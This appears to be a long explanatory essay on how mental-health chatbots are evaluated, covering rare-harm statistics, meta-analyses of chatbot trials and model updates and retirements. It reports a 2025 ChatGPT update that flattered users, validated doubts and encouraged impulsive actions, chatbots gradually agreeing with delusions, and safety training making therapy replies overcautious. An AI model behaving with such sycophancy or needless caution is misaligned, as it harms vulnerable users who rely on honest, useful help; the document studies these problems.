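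Even a careful count of people who got worse is hard to interpret without a control group. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* pools data from 3,805 people in trials of online CBT programs used without a therapist. Among those given the programs, 5.8% got substantially worse, but their odds of deterioration were 38% lower than in the control groups. Without that comparison, the 5.8% might have been mistaken for harm caused by the programs, when on balance they seem to have protected people.

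Researchers can instead judge each event separately. *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis* examined reports of 593 adverse events that trial teams shared from 18 evaluations. The teams had linked only 29 (4.9%) to the treatment or the trial itself. That is reassuring if the teams judged correctly, but almost one report in ten was too vague to show what had happened to the participant. With a generative chatbot, someone would also have to read the conversation to see whether a reply had contributed to the event.

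Automatic safety alerts are a poor substitute for this work. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants in a pilot set off an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none met the criteria for contacting the person. The number of alerts depends on how the developers set the filter, so an update that made it more sensitive would produce more alerts even if users were no more distressed.

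### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a trial the size of Therabot's ends without a single suicide attempt among its 106 chatbot users. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* users get through without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁶ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.028

So the true rate could be as high as 2.8%, or one user in 36. When a trial records no events, dividing 3 by the number of users gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, known as the rule of three. If a chatbot led one user in 1,000 to attempt suicide, a trial of this size would have about a 90% chance of recording no such attempts. If a million people then used the chatbot, about 1,000 of them would be harmed.

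Researchers would need about 3,000 users without an event to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, or about 4,700 users if one had an event. The calculation assumes that they would have noticed every event, and it applies only to people like the participants, under the same conditions and over the same period. It would not cover people at risk of harming themselves, whom several trials excluded, or customers of an app without the human supervision that Therabot had.

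Some people attempt suicide without ever using a chatbot, so in a larger trial researchers would expect attempts in both groups and would have to compare the rates. If the rate without a chatbot were 1 in 1,000 and the chatbot doubled it, they would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All the trials described so far had less than a tenth of that number in each group.

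Model updates make it harder to rule out rare events. Suppose a seller has observed 1,000 users without an event on each of three successive base models. It can pool these users into a sample of 3,000 only if it can assume that all three models are equally safe. Otherwise, it can rule out only rates above 3 in 1,000 for the newest model. The hypothetical three-year trial described earlier would enroll about 390 chatbot users a year. At that pace, reaching 3,000 would take nearly eight years, during which the supplier would replace the base model about ten times.

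The assumption that two versions of a model are equally safe can fail within months. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August version gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation lengthened, while the October version held up better. A count of events under the August version would therefore have been a poor guide to the October version's safety. If an update instead made a model less safe, the earlier count would be falsely reassuring.

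### Evidence of harm from outside the trials

Because trials are poor at detecting rare harm, researchers have also looked for it in other ways. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) gathered 119 articles. Of these, 32 discussed possible harms in general without collecting data. Another 29 examined the use of chatbots for mental health support, and in 18 of those, researchers sent chatbots invented messages, such as one written as if by a suicidal user, and graded the replies. These tests show that chatbots sometimes answer badly, but they cannot show whether a person who read the answer would follow dangerous advice or ignore it.

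The largest group, 36 articles, concerned dependence. More than half of these measured chatbot use and distress only once, so they could not establish which came first. In a study of 3,843 adolescents questioned twice, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This supports the critics' explanation of the MIT and OpenAI results, at least for teenagers. Of the seven articles on delusions, six were theoretical. The strongest evidence of cause and effect came from 15 articles about people who relied on chatbots to think for them. Some of these were experiments in which people performed worse on later tasks.

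Diel and colleagues write that they identified no randomized trials of harm, although they cite the MIT and OpenAI study as one. That study was a randomized trial, but they cite it for the effects of heavy use, which was not randomized. They deliberately left out articles about benefits, so their review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

News reports are another source, and *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviews them. Diel and colleagues caution that individual cases and lawsuits are not representative and do not prove that a chatbot caused a death or a delusion. A cluster of similar cases can still alert researchers to a danger that the trials were too small to detect.

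### Following whole conversations

Morrin argues that researchers look for danger at the wrong point. Most safety tests grade a chatbot's reply to one message or its last reply in a short exchange. But the worrying cases that clinicians describe often develop over days or weeks and hundreds of messages, as a user becomes more certain of a false belief, sleeps less and withdraws from other people. Each reply might look acceptable on its own. For example, someone who writes that his neighbors are watching him might get sympathy in the first reply, a request for more detail in the fifth and agreement in the fortieth.

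Morrin proposes grading the whole conversation turn by turn. Researchers would record when the chatbot first supports a false belief, whether it later corrects itself, how soon it suggests help, and whether it keeps suggesting it. They would also check the short tests that are practical to run against much longer conversations, since safeguards that work for five messages may weaken after fifty.

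Two people can write the same words in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin therefore wants researchers to supplement transcripts by asking users after conversations how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then find out how the users slept and what they did. With consent, they could also link donated transcripts to health records showing hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm.

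Trial teams could adopt much of this now. Therabot's developers already read every message, and adding a question about sleep or certainty to the daily prompts would take little effort. Privacy is the harder problem, because a complete record of someone's conversations with a therapy chatbot, linked to their medical records, would be extremely sensitive.

This approach could be especially useful for testing updates. Lost sleep and growing certainty are much more common than suicide attempts, so researchers might be able to compare two versions of a system with hundreds of users instead of tens of thousands. They would first have to learn which of these signs precede serious harm. Morrin's article is a proposal and doesn't provide that evidence, but linked health records could.

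## What the pooled trials show

A few hundred participants are often too few to measure a chatbot's average effect on symptoms precisely, let alone a rare harm. Researchers therefore combine trials in a meta-analysis to calculate an average effect. One published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026 covers 20 randomized trials of generative chatbots. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the chatbots reduced depression by an average effect size of 0.21 (95% range 0.02 to 0.41) and anxiety by 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31). An effect size of 0.21 is about 1 point on the PHQ-9, given the usual spread of scores.

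The reviewers rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias, four as raising some concerns and two at low risk. On GRADE, a standard scale for the certainty of medical evidence, they rated the findings low to very low, which means the true effects could be substantially different. Few trials followed people for more than three months. A stricter statistical method widened the range for depression to −0.04 to 0.46, which includes no effect.

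It makes little practical difference whether the lower end of the range falls just above or just below zero, because both ranges are compatible with almost no benefit and with a benefit of around 0.4. The risk of bias is a bigger problem, because no statistical method can remove it.

### How reviewers average trials that disagree

The simplest way to pool trials is to weight each one by the inverse of its sampling variance, which measures how much chance is likely to have affected its result. For an effect size, this variance is roughly 4 divided by the number of participants, so a trial of 500 people counts ten times as much as a trial of 50. This makes sense if every trial estimates the same true effect, but a chatbot probably has a different true effect when compared with a waiting list than when compared with a workbook.

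In a random-effects meta-analysis, reviewers assume that the true effects vary around an average. They estimate the variance of those true effects, written τ² (tau squared), and add it to each trial's sampling variance:

weight = 1 ÷ (sampling variance + τ²)

If the true effects vary a lot, τ² is much larger than the sampling variances, and large and small trials count almost equally. With a τ² of 0.33, as in one meta-analysis of chatbots, the trial of 500 people would count only 1.2 times as much as the trial of 50. If small trials tend to exaggerate effects, that therefore strongly influences the average.

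The November meta-analysis had an I² of 63% for both depression and anxiety, meaning that an estimated 63% of the variation among trial results was not due to chance. I² does not measure how large that variation is. Chance hardly affects the results of very large trials, so even trivial differences in their true effects can produce a high I².

The stricter method is the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman adjustment. An ordinary 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average and is calculated as if the estimate of τ² were exact. With the adjustment, reviewers recalculate the standard error from how widely the trial results scatter and replace 1.96 with a multiplier that grows as the number of trials shrinks, from 2.09 for 20 trials to 4.30 for three. The adjustment widened the range for depression in the November meta-analysis by 28%.

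### Other meta-analyses of chatbots and apps

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) pooled 14 trials and found an average effect of 0.30 (0.004 to 0.59) across depression, anxiety, stress and other negative outcomes. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren et al., 2025) compared nine studies of scripted chatbots with six of generative ones. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha et al., 2026) pooled 39 trials, in 31 of which the chatbot selected its replies from prepared material.

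Torous cites as a benchmark a 2024 meta-analysis of 176 trials of all kinds of mental health apps. Its results also appear in *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, a review from the American Psychoanalytic Association. In the table, positive numbers favor the chatbot or app, and 95% ranges are in parentheses.

| Meta-analysis | Trials | Comparators | Depression | Anxiety | Certainty |
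|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026, as reported by Yesil | 20, generative | Mixed, apparently including other conversational programs | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) | Low to very low; 14 trials at high risk of bias |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14, generative or partly generative | Anything without a chatbot | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) | 5 trials at high risk of bias, 9 with some concerns |
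| Du and colleagues, scripted | 9 | Human care, books or nothing | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | Mostly low risk of bias, on a lenient reading |
| Du and colleagues, generative | 6 | Human care, books or nothing | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) | Very imprecise; only 3 studies measured depression |
| Sohn and colleagues | 39, mostly scripted | Anything, including other chatbots | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) | 35 trials at high risk of bias |
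| 176 app trials, as reported by APsA | 176, all kinds of app | Mixed | 0.28 | 0.26 | More precise, because there are far more trials |

The averages for depression mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.5, but the meta-analyses are not independent of each other. At least five of the 14 trials that Zhang and colleagues pooled, including Therabot's, are also among the 39.

Torous describes the estimates for chatbots and for apps in general as nearly identical. This weakens the case that chatbots are a breakthrough, but it doesn't prove that conversation adds nothing, because the trials differed in their participants and comparators. Chatbots once seemed to have a clearer advantage. They made up about 5% of the apps in the 176-trial meta-analysis, and APsA gives their average effect as 0.53 on depression but only 0.18 on anxiety. The average for depression was much lower in the later pool of 39 trials.

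*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, includes an 18-trial meta-analysis that found an effect of 0.26 on depression and called it similar to that of face-to-face therapy. But when Harrer and colleagues pooled trials of psychotherapy for depression, even their lowest estimate was 0.65. Neither figure comes from a direct comparison of chatbots with therapists, so they cannot show how much better therapists are, but they do not support the claim that the two are similar.

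The reviewers also disagree about the quality of the trials, even when they use the same tool, Cochrane's RoB 2. Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of 39 trials at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew they had a chatbot and rated their own symptoms. Du and colleagues considered the risk from measurement low because the trials used validated questionnaires. The harsher rating is more convincing, because participants who hope the chatbot will help can still overstate their improvement on a validated questionnaire. However, almost any trial of a therapy app with self-rated symptoms would receive that rating, and a high risk of bias does not mean that the result is wrong.

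### Why the averages differ

The choice of trials matters more than the statistical method. Several of the trials pooled by Zhang and colleagues had little to do with therapy. In Japan, 85 surgical patients asked ChatGPT about their anesthesia. In China, doctors used ChatGPT to help explain knee replacement to 55 patients, and two other trials tested chatbots that helped students practice spoken English. All four trials measured anxiety, but worry about an upcoming operation is quite different from an anxiety disorder.

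The average effect was 0.77 for chatbots designed mainly for company and emotional support, and 0.007 for those designed to help with a task. The estimate for the supportive chatbots is imprecise, but if the gap is anywhere near that large, the overall average of 0.30 is a poor summary of both kinds. The paper's count of 6,314 participants is also misleading, because the 14 sample sizes in its table add up to 2,375. The larger figure probably counts many people several times, once for each outcome.

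The effect on depression also varied with how ill the participants were. In the 39-trial pool, it was 0.64 in clinical groups, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in people recruited without regard to symptoms. Sohn and colleagues suggest that part of this pattern may reflect the tendency of extreme scores to drift back toward the average. But this should affect the chatbot and comparison groups equally, so it cannot easily explain a difference between them. A likelier explanation is that people with few symptoms have little room to improve, as in the Rosie trial. The "clinical" groups also included people with diabetes, arthritis and Parkinson's disease who may not have been depressed.

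The choice of comparator should also affect the results, but the meta-analyses have not detected much difference. Zhang and colleagues found that effects were only 0.07 larger in trials with passive comparators, such as waiting lists, than in trials with active ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they counted routine care and continued school support as active. Students in those groups might have received only what they would have had anyway, so the two categories overlap.

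*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, an October 2026 meta-analysis of trials with university students, shows a sharper difference between comparators. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) compared with little or no intervention. The chatbot MYLO did slightly worse than another conversational program, by 0.17, but this average came from only two comparisons and its range runs from 0.91 worse to 0.58 better. The contrast fits the individual trials, in which chatbots have done best when compared with people who got nothing, but it is far too uncertain to establish how much of the benefit disappears against a stronger comparator.

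Small trials may also exaggerate the averages, because those with disappointing results are more likely to go unpublished than large trials with similar results. Sohn and colleagues used Egger's test, which checks whether less precise trials report larger effects, and found this pattern for depression (*p* = 0.002) but not clearly for anxiety. They caution that the test is less accurate when trials vary as much as these do. Zhang and colleagues estimated that clearly significant results were about 3.5 times as likely as others to enter their pool. Correcting for this unexpectedly raised their average from 0.41 to 0.54, so the correction is hard to trust.

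Mistakes in copying data from trials can also distort an average. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 11 trials, found an average effect of 0.46 with an I² of 87%. When the reviewers removed the trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, presumably the original comparison of Woebot with an e-book, I² fell to 60%. But that trial's published effect size was 0.44, almost exactly the average, so removing it should not have made the other results look more consistent. The reviewers probably recorded a much larger effect. Mistaking the standard error of a group's average for the standard deviation of its members' scores is a common error that would explain this. With about 35 people per group, it makes an effect look roughly six times too large.

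For anxiety, the conclusion can depend on which trials are pooled. The meta-analysis of university students found a benefit of 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) over little or no intervention. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled eight trials of CBT chatbots and found a benefit of 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15). The two ranges do not overlap, and someone who read only one of these papers would have no reason to think the question was still open.

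### The likely range for the next chatbot

A hospital that wants to buy a chatbot needs to know how well that chatbot is likely to work. The 95% ranges given so far are confidence intervals, which describe uncertainty about the average effect across all chatbots. With enough trials, reviewers could know that average almost exactly, even if individual chatbots ranged from useless to excellent. A prediction interval estimates where the true effect would fall in a new, comparable trial, so it also accounts for variation between trials.

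Zhang and colleagues report the numbers needed to calculate one. The standard error of their average of 0.30 is 0.14. The variance is 0.332 between trials and a further 0.039 between outcomes within the same trial. The multiplier for a pool of this size is about 2.1:

0.30 ± 2.1 × √(0.332 + 0.039 + 0.14²) = 0.30 ± 1.31

The interval runs from about −1.0 to 1.6. On the PHQ-9, that would be from 5 points worse than the comparator to 8 points better. If true effects follow a bell curve, the next chatbot has roughly a 30% chance of doing worse than its comparator. The paper gives a different interval, −0.85 to 1.67, with a midpoint of 0.41 rather than 0.30. That midpoint matches the uncorrected average in the paper's analysis of publication bias, so the published interval may have come from that analysis. Both intervals range from serious harm to a larger benefit than Therabot's.

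The calculation probably exaggerates how much chatbots themselves differ. Some of the variation comes from combining surgical patients with depressed adults, and some from differences in how well researchers ran their trials. The calculation therefore doesn't show that three in ten therapy chatbots make people worse. A seller would still be wrong to advertise the average of 0.30 as the expected benefit of a new product.

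The 11-trial meta-analysis found less variation, but its prediction interval still runs from −0.58 to 1.50, compared with −0.10 to 1.02 for the average effect. More trials would narrow the range for the average, but they would narrow the prediction interval much less unless reviewers could also explain why the effects vary, for instance by separating trials by illness, comparator and type of chatbot.

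### Why the results do not favor scripted chatbots

In the comparison by Du and colleagues, scripted chatbots had a statistically significant effect on depression and generative ones did not, but this doesn't show that scripted chatbots work better. The estimated effect was larger for generative chatbots (0.41, compared with 0.27 for scripted ones). It missed significance because it came from only three studies. With so few, the 95% confidence interval extends at least 4.30 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.96. The interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, so generative chatbots could be harmful or more effective than any known treatment for depression.

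To find out which kind works better, reviewers have to test the difference between them directly. Du and colleagues did this and estimated that scripted chatbots were 0.095 less effective than generative ones against depression, with a range from 0.75 less effective to 0.57 more effective. For anxiety, scripted chatbots were 0.53 less effective, with a range from 1.31 less to 0.26 more. Neither result establishes that either kind is better. Sohn and colleagues also found no significant difference and warned that eight generative trials might be too few to reveal one.

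Nobody has shown that the two kinds produce the same clinical results, either. Yesil warns health systems against paying more for language models when simpler programs "achieve equivalent clinical trajectories", but Du and colleagues' range for depression extends more than half a standard deviation in either direction, which is far too wide to show equivalence. The warning may still be sensible, since a buyer should not pay extra for an unproven advantage.

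*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress and Promoting Health Behaviors*, a 2025 meta-analysis of trials in adolescents and young adults, found a significant difference between kinds of chatbot (*p* = 0.03). Chatbots that retrieve prepared replies had the most reliable effect on depression, followed by those that follow fixed rules. Generative chatbots had a potentially large but very uncertain effect. Retrieval and rule-based chatbots both choose from existing text, so the significant result may reflect a difference between two types of scripted chatbot.

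Even a precisely measured difference between generative and scripted chatbots would not show what caused it, because the trials were not randomly assigned to use one or the other. In the studies that Du and colleagues pooled, three of the five comparisons of generative chatbots for anxiety were with human care, whereas scripted chatbots were more often compared with a book or no treatment. An earlier version of their paper stated that language-model chatbots had "clinical significance for anxiety" but did little for depression, whereas the published version found no robust evidence that they helped with either. Four of the five authors work for a technology company, though neither conclusion obviously favors one kind of product.

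### Averages over retired models

The reviewers disagree about which chatbots are generative. Zhang and colleagues classify XiaoE, a Chinese chatbot tested in 2022, as generative, while Sohn and colleagues say it retrieves prepared replies. The 14-trial pool also includes Elomia, a Ukrainian chatbot that the paper lists as using RoBERTa, a model designed to analyze text, not to write it. Another trial tested Replika when, according to the same table, it ran on an older type of neural network called an LSTM. These systems have little in common with Therabot, whose 2023 models are also old by current standards.

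The reviews mostly don't record which model version each trial used, so researchers can't use them to check whether effects have changed from one generation of models to the next. Zhang and colleagues' table gives a model number for only two of the 14 pooled trials (ChatGPT 4.0 and ChatGPT-3.5). It lists Therabot's model only as "LLM" and gives no chatbot name for three trials. Sohn and colleagues recorded each chatbot's name and whether it generated its replies, while Du and colleagues recorded only whether it was scripted or based on a language model. None of the three teams tested whether the effect depended on the model version.

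Du and colleagues recognized that models change, and dealt with this by excluding trials longer than 26 weeks. They listed "AI technology iteration" among several influences that could interfere with the results of a long trial. The limit makes the pool more uniform, but it removes the trials in which participants were most likely to experience a model update, and customers cannot avoid updates when they use a chatbot.

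An average over such a pool describes what happened to people who used a particular collection of chatbots, many of which no longer exist in the form tested. Using it as a forecast assumes that the next chatbot comes from the same population as the earlier ones. The prediction interval relies on the same assumption, because its formula allows for variation between chatbots but not for a trend. If models are getting steadily better or worse at therapy, both the average and the interval will lag behind the newer models' actual effects.

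With good records, reviewers could add each base model's release date to the analysis and look for a trend. They would need many more trials, because Zhang and colleagues judged that 14 were enough to test only three possible explanations for the variation. They would also have to separate the effect of newer models from other changes over the same years. For example, if researchers used stronger comparators as models improved, the measured benefit could stay flat even though the chatbots got better.

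Reviewers of language models in psychiatry have started to discuss the problem. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Johnson et al., 2026) reviewed general-purpose models, and *JMIR AI* then published a letter about version drift in such reviews, "Same Name, Moving Target," along with the authors' reply. Torous now asks researchers to specify whether they are evaluating a product, a model family or one version of a model. Reviewers can already find some versions in the original papers, such as the text-davinci-003 model in Woebot's generative trial. But in the trial that compared ChatMind with ChatGPT, some people may have switched between two models within one conversation, so even a complete record would list more than one model for the same group.

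## How deployed models change during and after trials

On July 6, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would retire several older models, including text-davinci-003. Eleven days later, Woebot's makers registered their trial of a generative chatbot built on that model. The last participant joined on October 27, according to Campellone and colleagues, and used the chatbot for two weeks. OpenAI switched the model off on its own service the following January, and the trial's results came out in 2025. That version of Woebot was not available to the public, so no customer lost anything, but the seller of a product already on the market could face the same timetable.

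### What six trials ran on

| Trial | When participants used the chatbot | Base model | Known changes during the trial | Results published | The base model since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot, generative version | October to November 2023 | text-davinci-003 | None | 2025 | OpenAI retired it in January 2024 |
| Afghan pilot | January 2024 | GPT-4 | None; each woman had a single hour | 2025 | OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 |
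| Therabot | Eight weeks each, before March 2025 | Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B | None | March 2025 | Anyone can still download both |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | Late 2024 and early 2025, in two waves | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for ChatGPT; the paper does not name ChatMind's | OpenAI updated GPT-4o between the waves | April 2026 | GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026 |
| Rosie, main trial | October 2023 to January 2026 | The registry entry does not name one | Probably some | Late 2026 | Unknown |
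| Rosie, Spanish pilot | May to October 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Staff fixed problems as users reported them | October 2026 | Anyone can still download it |

"None" in the fourth column means only that no change is known.

The main Rosie trial left the most time for its app to change. A copy of its registry entry on Syfrah (2023) shows that the first participant enrolled on October 13, 2023, and the last made her final visit on January 23, 2026. Depression was measured 12 months after randomization, so the last participant must have joined around January 2025, after the first had finished.

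The Rosie chatbot probably changed during its main trial. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* reports that the first pilot drew on about 73,000 passages from 60 sources. A program called Contriever searched those passages for the one that best answered a question, according to *Building and Demoing Rosie the Chatbot in the Community*. *Rosie en Español* describes a 2025 Spanish version with 122 sources and more than four million passages. In that version, Contriever picked 20 passages, a second program narrowed them to 10, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote a reply based on those. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, nine months after the main trial began. If later participants in that trial got replies from Llama 3.1, the earliest ones must have used something else, perhaps a search engine that didn't write replies.

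The other evidence is circumstantial. UMIACS's *AI With an Impact*, a University of Maryland article, lists "optimizing" the question-and-answer software among the computer scientists' tasks and says the app was in clinical trials at the time. The registry entry also lists a paper in *JAMIA Open* on developing an English and Spanish version, which came out on January 6, 2026, 17 days before the last participant's final visit. Gallagher calls the product a generative chatbot, but some of the 400 participants may have used a version that wasn't generative. If a later version helped, combining its users with those of an earlier, weaker version could have hidden the benefit.

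The Spanish pilot of Rosie shows that a system can change even when its base model does not. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on a university server, so no supplier could alter it. But during the trial they also corrected gaps in the reference material, translation problems and broken links, and each correction could change a reply. Tess's developers had refused to make such repairs until their trial was over, but it is hard to fault the Rosie team for correcting mistranslated health advice for new mothers.

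Kuta and colleagues recruited participants in November and December 2024 and again in February 2025. They describe ChatGPT's model as GPT-4o in both waves, but OpenAI's release notes list an update to GPT-4o on January 29, 2025. The researchers adjusted their results for recruitment wave. This would remove a seasonal change that affected everyone's mood equally, but it would not show whether ChatGPT helped people more in one wave than in the other. Testing that would have required comparing the difference between ChatGPT users and controls across the waves, and with 26 ChatGPT users and 19 controls in the first wave, the estimate would have been very imprecise.

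Therabot's base models are old but still available, because their developers published the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarized the Therabot trial's result for doctors in September 2026 and gave the evidence the top rating, "1 (Excellent)". Such ratings describe how well researchers conducted a trial, but a doctor could reasonably read this one as a judgment on any AI therapy app a patient has just downloaded.

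### Aliases, snapshots and retirement dates

A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model requests the model by name each time a user sends a message. The name may be an alias, which the supplier can point to a newer version at any time, or a dated snapshot, which should refer to the same version until the supplier retires it. If the company uses an alias, its chatbot can therefore change without any action on the company's part.

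Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, tested 41 models from eight developers and could find a dated snapshot for only five. They requested the rest by an alias or a version name, and the developers can update some of these without notice. To help detect changes, Flathers and colleagues saved the model name returned with each reply, along with a system fingerprint (a code identifying the supplier's setup) when there was one. Trial teams could do the same with little effort, but these records would not reveal every change. The paper cites a study in which a model's recommendations for treating depression shifted although its weights and prompt stayed the same.

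New models now arrive faster than most trials can recruit. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). Someone who joined the Therabot trial at the start of those seven weeks would still have had a week left. A chatbot seller can keep its current model when new ones come out, but it has to replace a model that is retired.

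OpenAI gave users of text-davinci-003 six months' notice before retiring the model. Anthropic's published policy is to give at least 60 days' notice, and 60 days is just long enough for one participant to complete an eight-week course but too short for a research team to recruit a few hundred. In November 2025, Anthropic also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It could then, in principle, bring back a model used in a trial, but outside researchers can't use a model that is only archived.

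Models with published weights avoid the problem, as in the Therabot and Rosie trials. But the seller has to run the model itself, and the model will fall further behind newer ones. Llama 3.1 8B was already a small model when Meta released it.

### What changed in ChatGPT

The first well-known measurement of drift was Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Half the numbers were prime, and random guessing would have scored about 50%. The share of its code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, but much of that drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around the code, so the code itself had not necessarily become worse. Those versions are no longer in use, but the code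 result is still a useful warning that test scores can change a lot when the substance of the replies has hardly changed.

A change more relevant to mental health came in late April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and ChatGPT began to flatter its users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It attributed the problem partly to a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that had weakened another signal that limited flattery.

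OpenAI had tested the update before release. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a randomized comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the tone was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. Kirk and colleagues' results with warmer chatbots suggest that a therapy company could easily make the same mistake. If Kuta's second wave had started two months later, some of the ChatGPT group would have spent several days with this version, and this might not have shown up in the average PHQ-9 score.

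Updates can also make a model safer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (October 2025) compares a new version of GPT-5 with the one released that August.

| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies, August version | Acceptable replies, October version |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 27% | 92% |
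| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult, so the August version's failure rate of nearly three-quarters does not apply to all its conversations about psychosis. The company also wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and graded the replies automatically. Clinicians who graded replies for the same project agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. Even so, the rise from 27% to 92% in replies that met the standard is too large to be explained by the grading alone.

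For some users, the most painful change was losing a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days after users protested. It removed GPT-4o again on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Some had signed petitions to keep the model, and some wrote about it as if it were a dying friend.

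These posts suggest that switching models can itself cause harm, which a trial of either model alone would miss. A patient who would do well with either chatbot might still feel abandoned when the old one disappears overnight. To detect this, researchers would have to follow people through an update and ask how they felt about it. The posts do not show how many people became ill, or whether the unhappiest users were already depressed.

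### The same case put to 41 models

Comparing models on identical questions gives some idea of what might change when a seller replaces one with another. Flathers and colleagues wrote 19 short cases, ranging from panic disorder to a recent bereavement. They wrote each case in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient, and followed each version with one of five questions, such as what the model would recommend or whether any medication would help. They sent every combination to each model three times and collected 35,055 replies. Another language model extracted the recommended treatments, and its results matched those of human coders about as closely as the coders' results matched each other.

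The models were most alike in the talk therapies they recommended. All 41 recommended CBT for generalized anxiety, and it appeared in 92.5% of the relevant replies. The leading treatments for borderline personality disorder, insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) appeared about as often. A seller could probably replace any of these models with another without changing the first therapy its chatbot suggests for a textbook case.

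The models differed much more in how they presented advice. Replies from 21 models almost never included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice, while 91% of replies from Qwen 3.5 Plus did. The table shows how often older and newer models from five families included this disclaimer when the question came from a patient.

| Family | Older model | Newer model |
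|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 31% (2.5) | 1% (3.7) |
| Kimi | 27% (K2.6) | 1% (K3) |
| Qwen Plus | 91% (3.5) | 51% (3.7) |
| Grok | 56% (4.3) | 40% (4.6) |
| Claude Opus | 2% (4.5) | 3% (5) |

Each percentage comes from 285 replies, so chance cannot explain the larger drops. However, Flathers and colleagues found no clear trend across all the families and generations, so a model's release date could not have predicted how often it would include a disclaimer. Whether fewer disclaimers are good or bad is also debatable, because a disclaimer may remind a patient to see a doctor or make her feel dismissed, as plain GPT-4's replies perhaps did in the Afghan pilot.

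The choice of model can also affect what a patient learns. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about what to do, the models recommended it in 92% of replies to clinicians but only 18% of replies to patients. Twenty-five models always mentioned it to the clinician and never to the patient. Four others, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, mentioned it to both. Part of the gap may arise because the clinician's question always named the diagnosis, while the patient's often only described symptoms. The figures for individual models are rough because each model gave only three replies to each person.

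Flathers and colleagues set no correct answers because experts often disagree about treatment. Their audit can show that two models differ, but not which would help a patient more. They also sent single messages with no system prompt, whereas a therapy app would add instructions, filters and a memory of earlier conversations. These additions might hide or enlarge the differences between models. The researchers plan to repeat the audit as new models appear, and it already needs repeating because it includes no models from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families.

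### When more caution makes worse therapy

Some changes that make a general chatbot safer might make a therapy chatbot less effective. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prolonged exposure, a treatment for PTSD. The patient describes a traumatic memory aloud and stays with the distress, which teaches her that she can survive it without being soothed. A therapist who calms her halfway through may reinforce her habit of avoiding the memory.

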